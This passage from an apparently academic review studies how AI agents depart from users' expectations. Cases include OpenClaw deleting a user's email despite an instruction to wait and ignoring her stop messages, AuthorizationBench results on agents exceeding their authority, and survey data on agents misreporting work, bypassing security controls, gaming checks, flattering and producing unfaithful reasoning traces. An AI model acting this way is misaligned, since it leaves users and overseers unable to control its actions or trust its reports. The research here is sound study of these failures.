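Pochampally and colleagues argue that students withdrew their trust because the email was irreversible and another person would see it, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect. Their main evidence is the submission check. They had labeled it the highest-stakes task, but its ratings resembled those of the low-stakes tasks.

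The comparison only weakly supports the point about stakes. OpenClaw named a file, but the stakes lay in submitting the assignment, which the student controlled and could do after checking the file. The task's "irreversible" label also applies to submission rather than to naming the file. If we accept the label, irreversibility alone did not produce the reaction, because the wish for approval was lowest in this task out of all five. If we drop the label, the email task is the only irreversible one and also the only one that reached another person, so the design cannot separate the effects of those two features.

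The email differed in other ways too. It had the lowest ratings for success and usefulness, so part of the fall in trust may be an ordinary reaction to a weaker result. It involved a student's standing with a professor. Every student did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so it was the first time they saw the agent act beyond the machine.

Each measure was a single question, so there is no way to check whether students understood it as intended. "Ask before acting" is much less clear when an agent compares internships and writes a recommendation than when it sends an email, because students may not have thought of comparing and recommending as acting at all. This could explain some of the gap between 4.65 and 2.50.

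The researchers acknowledge that they cannot isolate the cause, and they propose an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately while holding the stakes constant. An agent might permanently delete a private file, move one to a recoverable folder, send an email, or post a comment that the user can remove before anyone reads it. Half the participants could also get a confirmation step.

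A case from business suggests that visibility and irreversibility alone are not enough. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes how Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe had an agent get his clothes picked up for dry cleaning. It exchanged emails with the cleaner, arranged the time and watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup. The emails reached another person and he could not unsend them, yet he told the story as a success. He was unsure, however, about letting an agent answer customer feedback while he slept. This is one man's anecdote, but it suggests that the stakes matter, or at least who the agent is dealing with.

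Pochampally and colleagues suggest that designers let users set a rule for each type of action, such as always asking before sending an email and never asking before searching files. They did not build or test this. Such rules protect the user only if the agent still has them when it acts.

### An instruction to wait

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. On February 23, 2026, she wrote on X that OpenClaw had begun deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

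She summarized her instruction as "Confirm before acting". The developer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the full wording from her later post. She had asked OpenClaw to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and had added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent ran on a Mac mini in her home, and she messaged it from her phone.

Yue had reason to expect OpenClaw to wait. Goldman reports that the same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox. Yue called this her "toy inbox" and said the workflow's success there had made her overconfident. Those weeks fairly tested whether OpenClaw would follow the rule in a small inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and she thinks its size caused the failure.

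Yue believes that OpenClaw lost her instruction to wait through a process called compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. The window has to hold the conversation and whatever the agent reads, which here included the contents of a large inbox. When it fills up, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a shorter summary and continues from that.

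The reported details are consistent with compaction having removed the instruction to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that OpenClaw was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check this inbox "too". If the summary kept that job and the new inbox but dropped her instruction, deleting old mail would have looked like the next part of the work. The article also notes that she gave the instruction in the chat, not in the agent's separate memory file, where it would have survived compaction.

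Still, this is a diagnosis by the person it happened to, and she did not regard it as complete. When someone suggested that other standing instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply in which she wrote that perhaps she had missed one and that she had not yet figured that part out. A leftover instruction to be proactive and the loss of the instruction to wait could also both have contributed.

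### Four minutes of messages

Yue noticed the problem while it was happening. According to Willison, her screenshot shows the agent running one command after another, with comments that made its immediate goal clear. One comment described a "nuclear option" to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of mail to keep. Another read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

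At 6:00 p.m. she asked OpenClaw what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". OpenClaw kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

One X user told her that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. PC Gamer noted that she had tried variations on the command but never the word alone. If the user was right, the failure involved a mistaken mental model as well as a lost instruction. Her messages would have stopped a human assistant. They suit the intentional stance, in which one gives a rational listener a reason to change course. But stopping the software required an exact command. Knowing that command belongs to the design stance, and a person in a hurry is unlikely to look it up.

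The episode also shows a limit of the visibility that participants in Cheng and colleagues' staged sessions wanted from agents. Yue could see what OpenClaw was doing and understood it well enough to object within a minute or so, but she could not stop it from her phone.

### The agent's admission

Afterward Yue reminded OpenClaw that she had told it not to act until she approved, and asked whether it remembered. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the reply: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent apologized for trashing and archiving hundreds of emails and said it would not happen again. It also said it had saved a new rule to its memory, requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting.

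The agent's admission that it remembered the rule seems to conflict with the explanation that compaction had removed it. But Yue's question contained the rule, so the agent could have composed its answer from the question alone. Alternatively, a trace of the rule may have survived in the summary and the agent acted against it. Settling this would take the text of the summary, not the agent's own account. Such accounts warrant caution in general, since the reports of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding agents often matched the plan when their actions had not.

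The new rule moved the restriction from the chat to a file that compaction doesn't change. It did not address the failed attempts to stop the agent, and it still relied on the agent to follow it, since nothing outside the agent enforced it.

All the evidence for the episode comes from Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer acknowledged that none of it might be real. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but the agent itself reported deleting or archiving hundreds of emails. Most email services keep trashed messages for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover many of them. No stranger received anything, so if her alarm resembled the students' discomfort, it did not depend on an outside audience.

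Yue took much of the blame herself, calling it a "rookie mistake". At a technology conference in Barcelona the following week, the researcher Kate Crawford asked how anyone could trust such systems with delegated tasks if a safety specialist had trouble. Ahmed reports that Crawford warned of "accountability laundering", in which a company avoids responsibility by blaming the algorithm.

### Permission and authorization

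OpenClaw could delete the mail because Yue had connected it to the account, but she had not authorized the deletion. In everyday language, "permission" can mean either a computer setting that allows an action or a person's consent to it.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, distinguishes technical permission from delegated authority. Technical permission means that the platform will not stop an action, and access controls enforce it. Delegated authority means that someone assigned the work, and in organizations it rests on process and review. An engineer whose account can restart any service has technical permission to restart another team's service, but doing so is an unauthorized change if nobody asked for it.

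Kanchi writes *P* for the set of actions the system permits and *D* for the smaller set that the instructions assign. A violation is an action that changes something and lies in *P* but outside *D*. In Yue's case, *P* included reading, archiving and trashing mail, while *D* covered only reading it and making suggestions. Her approval would have enlarged *D* without changing *P*, but nothing in the software distinguished the two sets.

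One remedy is to shrink *P* until it matches *D*. If OpenClaw had had read-only access to that inbox, it could not have deleted anything, even after forgetting the instruction. Kanchi argues that organizations can't do this for every task, because assignments may change hourly and access rights change slowly. It is easier for a person with one important inbox, although Yue would have had to expand the access once she approved the suggestions.

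### Turning 44 cases into a benchmark

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuthorizationBench in October. The benchmark tests whether agents stay within their authority when the software lets them exceed it. The paper opens with a harmless version of Yue's accident, in which the agent removes only unimportant emails. A benchmark that measured only harm would not count this as a failure.

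The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, from social media, forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into what they call an authorization contract, listing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions considered outside the assignment in the source case. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the right fix, but it exceeds its authority if it posts on the forum from the user's account.

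The researchers turned each contract into a working task in a simulated environment, where the agent could finish properly but could also take the forbidden action. They then changed one feature of a task at a time, such as its setting, the harm that overstepping would cause, or the pressure on the agent. This produced another 242 tasks, for a total of 286 in ten areas of life and work.

They sorted the pressures into 14 types. One is close to Yue's explanation, with a large amount of ordinary material blurring or pushing out an early detail that set the limits of the task. Other types include a vague instruction, a tempting item next to the ones the user mentioned, and a proper route that takes more steps than a shortcut. Two types are malicious, including one in which a planted message orders the agent to do something.

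### One run in five

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and basic instructions). They ran 286 tasks on each of the 24 combinations, for a total of 6,864 runs. A language model judged whether the agent completed the task in each run and, separately, whether it overstepped.

| | Stayed within authority | Exceeded authority | Total |
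|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 5,118 | 1,209 | 6,327 |
| Did not complete it | 431 | 106 | 537 |
| Total | 5,549 | 1,315 | 6,864 |

Agents exceeded their authority in 1,315 of 6,864 runs, or 19.2%, which matches the reported rate. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. It was 19.1% in runs the agents completed and 19.7% in runs they did not, so a user can infer almost nothing about whether an agent stayed within its authority from the fact that it finished the job.

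More reasoning effort made no overall difference to how often agents overstepped (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Agents also didn't overstep significantly less when doing so would cause direct harm. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9% with direct harm and 20.8% without. In 87 other pairs, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than malicious messages did (23.5% against 17.6%).

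Every task was derived from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and each contains a pressure to do it again. The one-in-five failure rate therefore describes difficult conditions, and does not support the researchers' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Users' own reports offer some evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

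The benchmark could understate the rate. It counts only the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so an agent that overstepped in some other way would pass. Runs also ended after about five minutes or 35 turns, whereas Yue's accident came after weeks of use. Zhang and colleagues did not test OpenClaw. Two of the models they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, also helped construct the tasks, so comparisons between models call for caution. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest overall rate of the four and GLM 5.3 the highest, so there is no sign that helping construct the tasks lowered the rate for both.

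In a smaller test, the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 combinations. Agents completed the task within their authority in 75.7% of single runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of cases. One good run, such as one in Yue's toy inbox, therefore doesn't reliably predict the next, even on the same task.

### Asking first

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and task area, the odds of an agent exceeding its authority were 40% lower when it had consulted the user.

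This doesn't show that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more in tasks where the limits are easier to see. Also, in 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked the user something and overstepped, it asked only after its first forbidden action.

Another language model played the user in these runs, with instructions to approve anything within the assignment and refuse anything outside it. It always replied and never reversed a decision. Real users may be asleep or tired of being asked, and usage records are needed to learn how they respond to approval prompts in daily use.

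They may also not know where the boundary lies. To check the automated judge, a person labeled 100 runs and agreed with it in 97 of them about whether the agent had overstepped. In one disagreement, a performer had asked an AI agent to send their show dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The person thought this went beyond the request, but the automated judge classified it as useful context.

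The same problem would be more serious with the Virginia Tech email. A contract based on the wording "draft and send" would treat sending the email as part of the task. The benchmark would then record no violation, even though the student had wanted to read the email first.

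## What 163,487 Reddit posts and 73 users say about agents that depart from expectations

A benchmark contract has to list in advance what an agent must not do, so it misses expectations that users never put into words. Users often voice these expectations later, when they complain. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Microsoft (2026) gathered such complaints from Reddit and sorted them into types. They then asked 73 experienced users which types they had encountered.

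### Failures of conduct

The study defines an agentic delegation failure as a case in which an agent acting for a user departs from how the user expected the task to be carried out, even if the user never stated that expectation. An agent can finish the task and still fail in this sense, as in delegation regret. A poor result counts as a failure only if the agent's behavior caused it.

A post had to describe a specific incident that the poster had experienced or seen, so a remark that agents sometimes make things up did not qualify. The researchers also excluded success stories, advertising, posts about outages or slow service, and general complaints such as "the agent is annoying". They left out cases where the agent wasn't good enough at the task, such as when it could not solve a programming problem.

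An agent's conduct can be hard to separate from its ability. A user may see an agent fail to fix a bug, which shows limited ability, and in the same minute see it claim the bug is fixed, which misreports its work.

Other evidence suggests that conduct needs separate study. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50. Yet users interrupted the agent, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about half of all turns. Some of this pushback was about faulty code, so the figure is not a rate of delegation failures, but a single success score per session captures almost none of the pushback.

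### From 120 posts to 23 categories

Mittal and colleagues downloaded posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. After they removed deleted and non-English posts, 163,487 remained, from 82,951 users. They looked for communities about using agents for writing, research or office work, but found only small, inactive ones, so the collection leans heavily toward programming.

The first author read posts in each community until 15 described a delegation failure, and the resulting 120 posts were the basis for a first list of categories. The researchers then had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 search successive samples of up to 10% of the posts for failures that fit none of these categories. The first author reviewed every suggestion, and the researchers stopped when a round added no new categories. These rounds added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups whose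 initials spell MANDATE.

The model could propose a new category only when no existing one fit reasonably well. The procedure could therefore fill gaps in the first list but was unlikely to show that another way of dividing the failures would have been better. Mittal and colleagues present the taxonomy as something to extend.

GPT-5.1 then classified the whole collection. It found failures in 4,367 posts, or 2.7%, and because some posts described several, it extracted 6,623 instances.

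| Group | Share of instances | What one user reported |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent did something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reported updating 15 files but had not updated one of them |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | The user wanted recommendations and the agent began rewriting the text |
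| Social norm violation | 6.8% | The agent gave wrong answers with confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent replied with real customers' names and reservation times |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Judged on speed, the agent closed support tickets before customers confirmed a fix |

The largest single category was running on without progress (15.4%), followed by violating an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected procedure (11.5%).

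Some of the categories are opposites. Users complained that agents took consequential steps without asking (4.2%) and that agents asked when they should have gone ahead (1.2%). They also complained about agents that never stopped and agents that stopped too soon. One user could see a pause to confirm an edit as a failure while another saw it as a courtesy, and you couldn't tell which from a log of the agent's actions.

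The researchers had only users' accounts, so they could not check what an agent had done, and a label such as "deceptive optimization" partly reflects how an annoyed user interpreted the agent's behavior. This is a serious weakness for measuring how agents behave, but it matters less for studying how people interpret them, because a complaint usually describes both the behavior and the expectation it broke.

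### What the classifier's scores measure

To check the classifier, two of the researchers labeled 95 posts without seeing its labels, then settled their disagreements. Measured against their final labels, the classifier's precision averaged 0.95 across the categories, but its recall was only 0.66. The researchers had set its confidence threshold to favor precision, which makes sense for a collection of examples.

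Recall across the whole collection could be well below 0.66, because the classifier had already tagged 70 of the 95 posts as containing a failure. The other 25 were a random sample, and if roughly 2.7% of posts contain failures, on average fewer than one of those 25 would. The check therefore provides little evidence about how often the classifier missed every failure in a post.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, show how to check for such omissions. They derived 12 types of failure from 695 incidents in two public databases, then examined a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over. They found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies that the search had missed around 230. But all 23 fit the existing types, which matters more because missing examples damage a taxonomy less than missing categories do.

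Precision and recall suit this job because the classifier's labels can be checked against a right answer, which is what two careful readers agreed a post described. The scores don't measure whether the definition of a delegation failure was a good one. If the researchers had counted every unsolved programming problem as a delegation failure, their classifier could have scored just as well and produced a very different taxonomy. To decide what counts as a failure to a user, the researchers needed the complaints themselves and had to argue a good deal about where to draw the line.

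### Trends in complaints

Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of reported failures, while termination and resource failures rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so people gave them larger tasks, which can waste more time and money.

Records of actual sessions suggest the opposite about instructions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent violated an explicit constraint in 38.3% of the episodes and reported its own work inaccurately in 22.6%. Both shares grew between February 2025 and April 2026.

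These results may be compatible. The Reddit figures are shares of all reported failures, so a surge in complaints about wasted time or money pushes down the share for ignored instructions. Tang and colleagues have no category for such waste, and they could give one episode several labels, so in their data one type's share can grow without another's shrinking. They also found that the overall rate of episodes per user message declined, so constraint violations could grow as a share without becoming more frequent. People also post about some kinds of failure more readily than others. A developer whose agent ignores an instruction will probably just repeat it, but one whose agent used up a day's allowance and produced nothing may want to tell others. The session logs also omit any failure that a developer fixed by hand without telling the agent.

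To say how often agents misbehave, researchers need to know the total number of runs, including those without problems. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from Meta. The researchers built their categories from runs of a coding agent that developers had marked "Dislike", then used automated classifiers to apply them to about 42,900 runs sampled from five weeks of ordinary use. The agent misbehaved in at least one way in 29.2% of runs. It failed to follow instructions in 16.0% and got stuck in a loop in 5.2%, whereas Reddit users complained more often about agents running on without progress than about agents failing to follow instructions. These figures measure how often one company's agent misbehaved, but they do not show how many users minded, because most of the runs had drawn no complaint.

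### 73 users and five failures each

To estimate how often agents depart from expectations, Mittal and colleagues asked users directly. They surveyed 73 people in July and August 2026, of whom 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. Most used agents every day. Participants first described a time they had used an agent and said whether anything had gone wrong.

Each person then considered five of the 23 categories. For each one, they read its name, its definition and a scenario of about 150 words. GPT-5.1 had written the scenarios from real posts, and the researchers had reviewed them. In one scenario, an agent is processing refunds when the company changes the keys to its payment system. The agent starts editing the refund records directly, so they show refunds that customers never received. The user finds out only in a routine audit.

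Participants said whether they had experienced this type of failure, could imagine it happening in their work, or thought it would not happen there. They rated how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks again. They also described what they did or would do about it. Of the 365 sets of answers, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure.

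### Recall compared with recognition

Only 36 of the 73 opening accounts described a specific delegation failure, and together they covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading scenarios, participants together reported having experienced all 23. How often they recognized a category in the scenarios was nearly uncorrelated with how often they had recalled it in the opening accounts (rank correlation −0.06) or how often it appeared in the Reddit posts (0.03).

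| Category | Share of Reddit instances | Raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flattering or apologizing too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Sounding more certain than warranted | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check but missing its purpose | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
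| Exposing information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

No participant mentioned flattery when answering the opening question, though 13 of the 16 who later read about it had experienced it. Mittal and colleagues conclude that people need cues to remember the range of failures they have experienced. They use Reddit only to identify failures, and use the scenarios to estimate how common each one is.

The survey supports this division of labor better than it supports the claim about memory. Participants told one story in response to the opening question, while the scenarios covered everything that had ever happened to them. Someone who told a story about a lost file may also have remembered the flattery but thought it less worth telling. A fairer test would ask people to list every failure they could think of before they saw any scenarios. A vivid scenario may also lead people to count experiences that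 only resemble it. The researchers asked for an account of the latest occasion, which probably discouraged some people from saying yes too readily.

The survey results may also not correlate with Reddit because the two measure different things. The survey measures how many people have ever experienced a failure, while the Reddit data measures how often people report it. Flattery, for example, could be something every user has experienced but few post about.

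Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, so the estimates are very uncertain. When 11 of 17 people have experienced a failure, a standard 95% interval for the true share among similar users runs from about 41% to 83%. The survey can distinguish the top of the table from the bottom, but it cannot reliably rank the categories in between. This noise also pulls correlations toward zero. With 23 categories, a measured correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value between roughly −0.4 and 0.4, so the Reddit ranking could still be somewhat informative about frequency.

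The researchers also compared these estimates with how developed the research on each category is. They searched for papers, benchmarks, workshops and other signs of an active field, and found 214, of which only 20 concerned agents acting for a user whose expectations were at stake. Categories that more participants had experienced tended to have less developed research (−0.46). Running on without progress has no agreed name, while exposure of information, which one rater in 14 had experienced, has its own benchmarks and a workshop. Mittal and colleagues do not think research should simply follow frequency, since a rare leak of private data can do great harm.

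### Serious failures that are hard to notice

The more serious a category seemed, the harder people expected it to be to notice (−0.61 across the 23 categories). On a five-point scale, people rated bypassing a security control the most serious on average (4.24), followed by exposure of information (4.14). They rated an agent being wrong about which tools it had (1.83) and asking for needless confirmation (1.93) the least serious. The categories they judged both serious and hard to notice also included acting without asking, giving other agents too much authority, and misreporting what the agent had done.

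We would expect more serious failures to be harder to notice, because flattery appears on the screen, while an agent that disables a safety check does so where the user isn't looking. But the correlation may overstate this link, because it may partly reflect who rated which category. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who could only imagine it, and few raters had experienced the most serious types. Comparing categories among experienced raters only could test this, though there would be very few ratings for each.

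Participants could report only the failures they had noticed. Someone whose agent had bypassed a security control without their knowledge would have truthfully answered that this had never happened to them. The survey therefore undercounts hidden failures, and only people who noticed a failure could say from experience how easy it was to notice.

Other research confirms that people overlook agents' errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they reviewed a list of the agent's steps, and long lists overwhelmed them. In 152 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, nobody noticed an error until it had affected later steps or other people. One agent, from the app-building service Lovable, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized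 ones. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw. These are only the cases that somebody eventually discovered and reported, so public records, too, understate how often failures stay hidden.

Mittal and colleagues recommend letting users preview consequential tasks in a dry run, grouping the agent's steps by goal as it works, and showing evidence such as screenshots at the end. They did not test these ideas, but other researchers have built displays meant to make an agent's choices easier to notice.

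### Delegating again

On the five-point scale, people who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again than people who only imagined it, and they rated the failure 0.60 points less serious. Mittal and colleagues compare this to a known effect in research on risk, where people give a danger more weight when they have read about it than when they have lived through it.

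Two features of the survey could produce the same gap. Participants with experience rated their own latest episode, while the others rated one they imagined after reading a scenario, and the real episodes may have been milder. The researchers also recruited people who often delegate to agents, so the result describes people who kept using agents and probably misses those who gave up after a bad failure.

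Those users had changed how they worked, or said they would. The researchers sorted the longer-term changes into new instructions, new permissions, more checking by hand, and a mix of other changes. New instructions were the most common, at 36% among people who had experienced the failure. People tended to renegotiate according to the type of failure, restricting an agent's permissions after it overstepped and checking the work themselves after an agent misreported it.

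Participants who had experienced a failure relied more on instructions and checking, while those who had only imagined one proposed new permissions more often. The researchers take this as a sign that experienced users are more pragmatic. But instructions protect users less than permissions do, as Summer Yue found with OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition in a prompt does not work as a boundary because the agent weighs it against its other instructions. Users may prefer instructions because they are quick to write, or because many products offer no permission narrow enough to help.

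One participant described an agent that changed more than it was asked to. The participant discarded all its changes, redid the fix by hand, and began stating the limits of each task and reading every change before accepting it. But they called the failure only slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again, so neither rating reflects how much work it caused. For some users, that work outweighs the benefit of using an agent. A Reddit user whom Mittal and colleagues quote at the start of their paper said that "babysitting" most of an agent's actions took several times longer than doing the task alone.

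## Showing users the choices an agent made for them: Sidecar and Agentic Path Maps

A user can object to an implicit decision only if they know the agent made it. Researchers have tried showing people these decisions while the agent works and after it finishes. An agent can also ask before it acts, which may save the user from reviewing anything.

### Watching an agent work

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) began with what people do while they wait for an agent. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, interviewed 12 daily users at a large technology company. They asked each person to describe their last two or three actual waits rather than their usual habits.

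The waits were hard to predict. One person said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the agent for errors and wrong assumptions. This sometimes worked, as when one of them stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they mostly could not make sense of the reasoning trace, the running text in which an agent sets out its steps and apparent reasons. One said, "I don't know what it's doing", and fell back on trusting the agent because they could not evaluate its work. Another regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

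People who left during a wait often stayed away longer than they meant to. Eleven had switched to other work, and seven had picked up their phones or opened social media. They wanted help with the wait, but not if it demanded their attention. One expected to react to prominent suggestions with "don't tell me what to do".

### From a live run to a card

In response, Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a browser extension that adds a second chat beside the agent's own. They illustrate it with a fictional product manager, Maya, who asks an agent to build a web app for organizing potlucks, where each guest brings a dish. She specifies that users should be able to assign dishes to guests and view the menu, but not how many dishes a party needs or what to do about allergies.

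1. Sidecar detects from the browser's network traffic that Maya has sent a prompt and is now waiting.
2. It collects the conversation, her prompt, the reasoning trace, the agent's code and any preview of the app. Much of the code never appears on screen, so Sidecar reconstructs it from the data the browser receives.
3. Until the run has produced enough evidence, Sidecar offers only ideas drawn from her prompt.
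4. A small, fast language model then looks for choices the agent made that the prompt had left open, and turns them into decision cards. Here the agent has written a formula that calculates the number of dishes from the number of guests.
5. The model also looks for directions the task could take but hasn't, and turns these into exploration cards. One suggests tracking dietary restrictions.
6. Each card first appears as a line of small text under the side chat. When Maya opens the one about the formula, she sees the code that contains it.
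7. She can ask the side chat about a card, request a picture of an idea, or draft an instruction. Sidecar can't change the app, and the agent receives nothing until Maya sends it herself.

Sidecar offers more cards as the wait gets longer and the agent does more, but holds back new ones while the user is typing to the agent. Before the agent has finished the app, a decision card gives Maya some of the evidence of understanding that common ground requires.

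### Sixteen people with and without Sidecar

The researchers then had 16 people at a large technology company each do two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web tools, such as a potluck organizer, and half made sets of short promotional videos. The task descriptions were deliberately vague. While waiting, participants could do whatever they normally would, as long as they kept the agent's page open.

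A typical wait lasted a little over a minute in both conditions. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and in 7 of 63 with it. These figures leave out some distractions, since one participant stayed on the agent's tab and used a phone.

Participants also rated each condition from 1 to 7.

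| Median rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.268 |
| Noticed choices they had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.004 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.005 |
| Attention drifted from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.018 |
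| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |

The last five differences remained significant after a correction for the survey's 11 questions. The first two were not significant, although those questions come closest to measuring what decision cards are meant to do. The study therefore shows that people thought about more options with Sidecar, but it does not show that they understood the agent better or noticed more of its choices. The medians for those two questions rose, and 16 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. As in the survey of delegation failures, people also could not report what they had missed.

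The interviews give more reason to think the cards helped. Six participants said they noticed decisions they didn't want while the agent was still working. One saw from the cards what kind of game the agent was building, realized they wanted something else, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared.

Users want to take back only some of an agent's implicit decisions. A designer with no coding background received cards about an algorithm in her app and found them irrelevant, because she had deliberately left such matters to the agent. She would rather have known where the agent got the spacing and fonts.

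Mental demand doubled with Sidecar. Some of this was welcome thinking about the task, but participants also had to interpret the cards and relate them to the agent's work. One described a loop in which new suggestions arrived while they were still following up on the last one. Some increase was likely, since people without Sidecar were free to text or shop while they waited.

Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar as a whole, so the side chat could account for much of the effect. Fourteen of the 16 participants typed in it, while participants opened only 45 of the 112 suggestions. Each person attended one session with assigned tasks, and five mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. The study does not show whether the finished apps and videos came closer to what people wanted.

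### Whether a trace shows what drove an action

Sidecar bases many of its cards on the agent's reasoning trace. If the trace doesn't reflect what produced the agent's behavior, a tidy card could make a false explanation easier to believe.

People are poor at judging from the text of a reasoning trace which steps influenced later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked participants which step had causally influenced a later one, and checked the answers against counterfactual measurements of each step's influence. Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

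Language models also struggle, which matters more for Sidecar because a model writes its cards. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a model's solution to a maths problem affected its final answer. They had the model continue 50 times from the point just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached the original answer. The importance of the step is the difference between the two rates:

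importance = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before it)

In one solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the step changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. A reader would have had little reason to treat the two remarks differently.

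Du and colleagues then had other language models pick out the important steps from the text. Larger models did better than chance but fell far short of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Specially trained models reached roughly half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% of it when the answer was right.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine openly available models internally settled on an answer with when it appeared in their reasoning traces. The two often differed, and the most common pattern was that the trace continued with more reasoning after the model had settled.

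All three studies concern reasoning toward an answer, and the two that measured models directly used fairly small ones, so the figures may not apply to a large agent building an app. The objection is also stronger for the agent's reasons than for its choices. Maya can check the dish formula in the code, but if a card said the agent chose that formula because guests tend to bring too little, the trace would be her only evidence. Sidecar cites the evidence for each card, so a user can tell which kind of claim the card makes. It seems safest to use the cards to learn what the agent chose and to be wary of any reasons they give.

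An app contains far more choices than Sidecar's short list of cards can show, and a language model decides which ones appear. Many participants said they attended more to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, so a choice without a card could become even easier to miss. Researchers could measure the selection's precision and recall by listing the choices in a finished run, then counting how many cards described real choices and how many important choices had a card. Pu and colleagues report neither figure.

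### The path an agent did not take

A faithful trace can also leave a user with the wrong result. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Usman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps, confirms that the price matches the website, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. At the entrance, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the students lived in the state.

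The researchers call such a price task-valid (correct for the request as written) but not user-valid (correct for this particular user). The trace was accurate about the website, but the teacher needed to know that residency affected the price. The trace didn't show this because it recorded only the path the agent took, not where another would have led.

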